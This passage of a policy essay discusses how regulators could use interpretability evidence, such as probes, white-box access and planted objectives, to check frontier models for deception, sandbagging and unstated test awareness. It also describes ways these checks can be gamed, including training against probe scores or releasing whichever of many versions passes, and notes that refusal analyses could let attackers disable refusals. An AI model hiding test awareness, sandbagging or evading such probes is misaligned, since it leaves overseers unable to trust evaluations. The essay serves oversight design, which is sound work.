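However, a company that leaves probes out of its SB 53 framework may not have to report their results, and one that never examines its model's internals has no results to report. Regulators could fix this by requiring companies to state whether they examined them. These statements could follow the format that *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes for papers at a major AI conference. Authors would list each safety claim with its scope, the material needed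 to check it and the remaining uncertainty.

A trigger for further testing can tolerate false alarms because each one mainly takes up staff time. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives an example of a result that should lead to more tests. Anthropic found stated test awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 0.8%, but internal methods found unstated awareness at 6.5%. That difference doesn't justify a fine, but it is a good reason to repeat the tests with steering.

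Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get access to a model's activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or test awareness. It also wants them to have the same steering tools as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show they are unnecessary. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but an inspector could easily check compliance. The Commission could include the rule in guidance on state-of-the-art evaluation. The Commission would also have to stop developers from dismissing every alarm with a plausible explanation, perhaps by having outsiders review a random sample of closed cases.

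**Corroboration in a safety case** is more demanding because someone may rely on it to release a model. Suppose a safe model is 9 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a behavioural test, and 3 times as likely to give a clean probe result. If the errors of the two tests are independent, a safe model is 27 times as likely to pass both. If the probe misses every unsafe model that passes the behavioural test, a safe model is at most 9 times as likely to pass both. Developers could check for this overlap by planting objectives in models that pass their behavioural tests and reporting how many of those models the probe catches.

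Independent reproduction also matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let authors mention a claim that outsiders can't check even confidentially, but not use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. The AI Office could apply the same rule to internal evidence in a Model Report that outsiders can't check.

A pass-or-fail limit on deception would require much better evidence. A developer whose model failed might also have no reliable way to repair it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four interpretability methods on a safety-critical task and concluded that the methods couldn't correct the model's errors, even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

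A minimum standard for the test would be more practical than a limit on the model. For example, a regulator could refuse to accept a clean result unless the same procedure had found at least 18 of 20 objectives that independent experts had secretly planted in versions of the developer's model. The experts would know the right answers, and both the regulator and the developer could check the count. Twenty models would give only a rough estimate, since 18 successes are compatible with a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%. Objectives that arise naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones.

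### Gaming, outdated methods and secrets

A developer could train its model to pass a probe test without making the model more honest. A regulator could ban the direct use of probe scores as a training signal, which Anthropic says it already avoids, and inspect training records to check compliance. But a developer can get a similar result without training on the scores, by testing many versions of a model and releasing one that passes. If each of 20 deceptive versions has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will.

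Regulators could respond by limiting the number of attempts and keeping their own probes and test examples secret. Seth and Sankarapu recognise the risk of gaming, but their verifier would follow code published by the developer, who would therefore know much of the test beforehand. They hope that three kinds of evidence will be harder to game than one, which is plausible, though a determined developer could optimise for all three.

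Methods may also become outdated faster than rules. A legislator who asked in 2024 which method to require might well have been told sparse autoencoders, which have since done poorly in practical comparisons. A law can avoid this problem by specifying the result instead of the method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a precedent from American consumer finance. The regulator told lenders that when they deny someone credit because of that person's spending, they must identify the specific behaviour responsible, whatever method they use to find it.

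A frontier law could similarly require a minimum detection rate on planted problems and leave the method to guidance that officials update regularly. Developers would have to revalidate a probe for each new model anyway. The drawback of this flexibility is more argument about whether a particular method is good enough.

Confidentiality is a concern partly because the weights could be stolen, but interpretability findings can also be dangerous. Seth and Sankarapu point out that an attacker could use an analysis of how a model refuses harmful requests to disable the refusals. A regulator should therefore be able to publish error rates and a verdict without publishing the mechanism the analysis identified.

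Secure enclaves could protect the weights during an inspection, but Seth and Sankarapu think today's enclaves can handle only probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters is still only a goal. Inspectors of the largest models will probably have to work on the developer's machines. They would need to confirm that they were examining the released model, for instance by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights.
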